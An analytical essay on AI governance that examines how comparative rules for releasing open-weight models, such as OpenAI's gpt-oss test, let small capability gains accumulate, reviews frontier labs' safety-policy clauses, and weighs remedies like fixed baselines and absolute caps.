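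Suppose the best open model scores 40% on ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Suppose also that the margin is 3 points and the threshold is 54%, the higher of the two expert baselines. If each release gains the full 3 points, the fifth exceeds the threshold, since (54 − 40)/3 is about 4.7.

| Release | Score | Lead over the previous model | Lead over the original baseline |
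|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 49% | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 52% | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 55% | 3 | 15 |

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so on the same assumptions about noise as before, a true 3-point lead at any one step would be statistically significant only about 9% of the time. There is a better than even chance that none of the five releases would show a significant lead over the one before. Comparing the fifth model with the original baseline would detect the 15-point rise about 88% of the time. The test can therefore usually detect the total rise, but only if somebody keeps the original baseline and runs that comparison.

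Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

The rule also doesn't limit how quickly the frontier can rise. A developer with a model 15 points ahead of the best open model could publish five versions of it in five weeks, each 3 points better than the last, and every version would pass. Leaving a developer's own earlier models out of its baseline would prevent this, but two developers could still raise the frontier by taking turns.

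For AI research ability, a margin measured in doublings of the time horizon lets the accepted ceiling grow exponentially. If the best open model has a horizon of 12.5 hours and each release may add half a doubling, the next four models could reach about 18, 25, 35 and 50 hours. Someone who thought 40 hours was dangerous would have four releases to notice the rise. The rise might also speed up, since models that are better at AI research help developers build their successors.

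### If other developers raise the baseline

Even a developer that allows itself no margin can still publish much more capable models over time if others don't follow the rule. Suppose other developers raise the open frontier from 40 to 60 over a year. The developer may then publish a model that scores 60, or 63 if it allows a 3-point margin, although it would have rejected the same model a year earlier.

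Mowshowitz made this point about gpt-oss, writing that as "irresponsible actors ratchet up their capabilities", a developer using OpenAI's rule gets to do so as well. He also worried about what "substantially" would mean in practice. In his view, OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and released it because it was not *too much* more effective than the models already available, and this process could then repeat.

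Following a rising frontier is different from raising it, though. Suppose careless developers raise the frontier by 1.5 points a month whatever anyone else does. A careful developer that publishes a model 3 points above the frontier brings that level forward by two months. The others then overtake the model, and the frontier is where it would have been anyway. Unlike in the table, the margins don't accumulate, because each lead disappears before the developer's next release.

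Small advances add up if other developers respond to them. A rival might train its next model on the new model's outputs, or rush to release a stronger model to regain the lead. Mowshowitz thought that a stricter rule of "no better at all" would need to be a norm. A developer that adopted it alone would give up its own small advances without stopping anyone else's.

### How an absolute threshold stops the rise

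Under the combined rule, a model also has to stay below the threshold T. In the ProtocolQA example, the developer could publish the first four models but not the fifth, and the frontier would stop just below 54% if everyone followed the rule. If another developer published a model that scored 60%, the first developer would still have to stay below 54%. Its open models would fall further behind as others improved, so it would have a growing incentive to raise the threshold.

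Suppose a developer raises T to the level of the strongest open model whenever a rival's open model passes T. The combined rule then allows everything the comparison alone would allow, except for any margin above the strongest open model.

A developer can also move a threshold without announcing a new number, by changing the tests, reinterpreting the definition, or requiring weaker safeguards above the threshold. For an open-weight model, weakening the required safeguards has nearly the same effect as raising the threshold, because the threshold matters mainly by requiring safeguards that an open release can't provide.

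If "dangerous" meant "more helpful than the models people already have", every release would make the threshold harder to reach. This kind of drift is easier to prevent, and OpenAI does so with fixed baselines of 2021 for biology and 2024 for AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023.

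Thresholds for AI research have been less stable. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The July version clarifies that a company would not cross it this way if its overall progress was steady or slowing, even if that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend gives less reason to expect that. This is sensible, but it means a company can rely heavily on AI research assistants without crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

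OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some evidence that a fixed threshold can slow a developer considerably. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It let some Astra training continue under stricter security.

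OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in August. The changes it had announced by then made its safeguards stricter, so a developer that can rewrite its own threshold doesn't always loosen it. But OpenAI already had a model that the old rules restricted when it was writing the new ones.

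### Clauses that respond to rivals' releases

All three companies say in their safety policies that other developers' models may affect the requirements they set for their own. These clauses mostly concern closed models, but they show how an absolute threshold could begin to shift as the most advanced models improve.

OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's release, as long as they stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI must share information to support its claim that they do, rigorously confirm what the rival did, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

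Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The conditions limit a race to the bottom because they let OpenAI approach the least careful developer's level of protection but not match it. But if that developer has published its weights, OpenAI could remain more protective with quite weak safeguards on a closed model. The condition about overall risk has the same weakness as the comparative test. OpenAI would apply it to one adjustment at a time, so several adjustments could each seem harmless even if their combined effect was not. Public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders count the adjustments.

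Google's policy is more permissive. When Google judges whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if that protection at least matches what other developers use for similar models. Google's conditions for accepting a model's risk don't require it to announce publicly that it relied on such a comparison.

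Google treats AI research ability differently in that it does not list other public models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards at its AI research thresholds. But it keeps the exception for matching others' security, and it allows an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. This exception covers even a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. For such a model, Google otherwise recommends very strong security and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic.

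Anthropic changed its approach more openly. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

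Anthropic may therefore go ahead with a model partly because others already pose similar risks. If the overall risk from the industry is high, Anthropic must publish a risk report that explains this reasoning, compares its models with competitors', and describes what it has done to promote regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Requiring their approval is a stronger check than an announcement because they can refuse.

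Some of Anthropic's commitments work in the opposite direction. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures. The commitment to delay resembles a comparative test for AI research, since a large lead creates an extra duty. But a rival's progress can end that duty, because it applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

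Whether the change was a mistake depends partly on how binding the old commitment was. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about these limits is better than leaving promises in place that a company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Safeguards would then weaken step by step, as each company cited the one that moved before it.

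### The record since gpt-oss

The best open models have certainly become more capable since August 2025. The size of the gain is harder to measure because no single test, including METR's time horizons, seems to cover all the main releases.

A rougher measure of an open model's level is the date by which closed models had reached it. For example, an open model that is four months behind in May matches the closed models of January. The table gives these dates based on lag estimates from Barry, Interconnects, Mowshowitz and Raschka. For gpt-oss, it uses o4-mini's release date because the two had similar general ability.

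| Open-weight model | Weights available | Matches closed models of | New high among open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | April 2025 | Slightly, on some biology tests |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | No estimate | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | January to April 2026 | Yes, at least in cybersecurity |
| GLM-5.3 | Late summer 2026 | Early 2026, in cybersecurity | Yes, in cybersecurity |
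| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | No estimate | Probably followed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By December 2026 | About September 2026 | Apparently |
| Ergo | By December 2026 | About June 2026 | Followed |

The estimates come from different people using different tests, so a gap of a month or two between models means little, but the overall rise is clear. Over 16 months, the best open models advanced from roughly the level closed models had reached in April 2025 to the level they had reached in September 2026, which is about 17 months of progress.

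In time horizons, this would be a rise of about 3.1 doublings if closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and 4.7 if they doubled every 3.6 months. A series of 7 to 10 releases, each half a doubling better than the last, would produce this rise, and each release could have passed a comparative test that allowed a margin of half a doubling. Developers published models often enough in this period to make such a series realistic.

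That probably isn't what happened, though. After gpt-oss, the new highs in the table came from Z.ai and Moonshot, and neither seems to have justified a release by showing that its model was only slightly better than existing ones. Some of the steps were also noticeable, such as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity. The comparative test might have blocked some of these releases if their developers had used it.

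So the rule can have directly caused very little of the rise. OpenAI applied it formally to one release, in one domain, and other developers soon published similar models. gpt-oss could have contributed indirectly if rivals learned from its outputs, but nobody seems to have measured this. The evidence fits the case in which other developers raise the baseline and developers who use the rule may follow.

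A single use of the rule also doesn't show that it is safe, because the margins add up only if developers use it repeatedly, each comparing its new model with the last one that passed. This hasn't happened yet, but it could if a government or an industry group made the test standard practice.

### What the rule would allow now

If OpenAI used only the comparison today, it could release a model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same test would have ruled out such a model by a wide margin in August 2025.

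The absolute threshold would probably prevent the release. The GPT-5.6 models were already High in both biology and cybersecurity in July 2026, so an OpenAI model that matched September's closed models would very likely be High in both. For a general-purpose model, the open frontier may therefore already have passed the point where T is the stricter limit. This inference is weaker for biology than for cybersecurity, because most estimates of the lag concern general ability or cyber skills.

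Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High. To keep releases possible, they suggested training methods that stop users from tuning a model towards dangerous tasks, and investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. Better defences would be a legitimate reason to raise T, but a rival's release would not.

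AI research ability is the exception, because even GPT-6 Astra is below High in that category. The absolute threshold would not stop OpenAI from publishing a model far better at AI research than any existing open one, and OpenAI has not said that it would apply the comparison to AI research. The cyber threshold may indirectly limit such releases, since a model that is very good at AI research will usually also be good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But that protection is accidental, and it would disappear if a developer could remove the cyber skills while keeping the research ones.

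### Ways to limit the rise

There are several ways to keep small advances from adding up. The table applies them to the ProtocolQA example, starting from 40% with steps of up to 3 points. The last column shows the highest score at which a developer could publish if other developers ignored the rule and reached 60%.

| Rule | Highest score if everyone follows it | Limit if others reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
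| Comparison with the latest frontier | No limit except a perfect score | 63% |
| Baseline fixed at the starting date | 43% | 43% |
| Shared allowance of 6 points | 46% | Up to 66% |
| No better than the open frontier six months ago | 40% | 60%, after six months |
| Comparison plus a firm cap at 54% | Just below 54% | Just below 54% |

**A baseline fixed at a date** would make a developer compare each candidate with the best open model of, say, January 2027, instead of the best one on release day. This is easy to check, because copies of the baseline model stay available and evaluators can retest it as their methods improve. But the comparison soon stops measuring what a release adds. If others publish much better models, the rule keeps blocking candidates that would give attackers nothing new.

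For AI research, the drawback would appear within months. At the doubling times used above, horizons grow by a factor of about 4.5 to 10 in a year, while a margin of half a doubling allows a factor of only 1.4. If open models keep pace with that growth, a developer with a baseline from January could publish very few competitive models by the summer. Resetting the baseline every year would help and would still be stricter than the present rule, because all the releases in a year would share one margin.

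**A cumulative allowance** would limit the total by which releases may raise the frontier over a period. Under an allowance of 6 points, developers could publish one model that raises the frontier by 6 points or two that each raise it by 3. This leaves them free to decide when an advance is worth making. But they would need a shared record, because if ten developers each had their own allowance of one doubling in AI research ability, together they could raise the frontier about a thousandfold. Someone would have to divide a common allowance among them, and a first-come, first-served rule would reward whoever published fastest.

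The rise is also hard to measure, because adding up many small, uncertain leads produces a very uncertain total. It would be better to test the newest model directly against the best model at the start of the period. That comparison doesn't distinguish developers who raised the ceiling from those who followed others, so the record would also have to show who was responsible for each advance.

**A required delay** could mean that no new model may exceed the open frontier of six months ago. No developer following this rule could set a record, so the frontier would stop rising if everyone followed it. If only some did, their models would be well behind. At the same doubling times, a model six months behind in AI research ability would have between a third and a half of the best open model's time horizon. Few users would choose it unless they had a special reason to trust its developer.

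A delay behind *closed* models would be less severe. Developers could publish weights once closed models of the same ability had been in public use for six months, so the open frontier would keep rising, but everyone would have time to discover new dangers first. This may be the easiest remedy to apply to AI research ability now, because METR has measured far more closed models than open ones. It would be slightly stricter than current practice if open models are about four months behind. But it sets no upper limit on the ability of released models. Six months of warning is useful only if people can prepare in that time, and faster progress would give them more to prepare for.

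**A firm absolute cap** is the only one of these remedies that stops the accepted ceiling from rising towards a dangerous level while leaving developers free to release models below it. It would have to allow no exceptions for what rivals have released. A developer could still change the cap when defences improve or when it learns that the threshold was in the wrong place, preferably with approval from someone who doesn't profit from the release. The cap puts careful developers and their users at a disadvantage. Once others pass it, careful developers can't release open-weight models as capable as the leading ones, and attackers can use the other models anyway.

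For AI research, it is hard to decide what to cap. OpenAI's High threshold describes help given to its own researchers, which outsiders can't measure. A time horizon would be easier to check. If the best open models are now at about 12.5 hours, they would reach a 40-hour cap in roughly six to nine months. If the horizons are systematically wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error discussed earlier, that date could move by about four to seven months in either direction. The date is imprecise, but the cap would not rise with the next release.

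Developers could also make the present rule more informative, without adopting a new limit, by comparing the new model with the best open model from a year earlier as well as today's best. In the ProtocolQA example, this would require one extra run of a 108-question test, and the fifth developer in the series would have to explain a lead of 15 points instead of 3.
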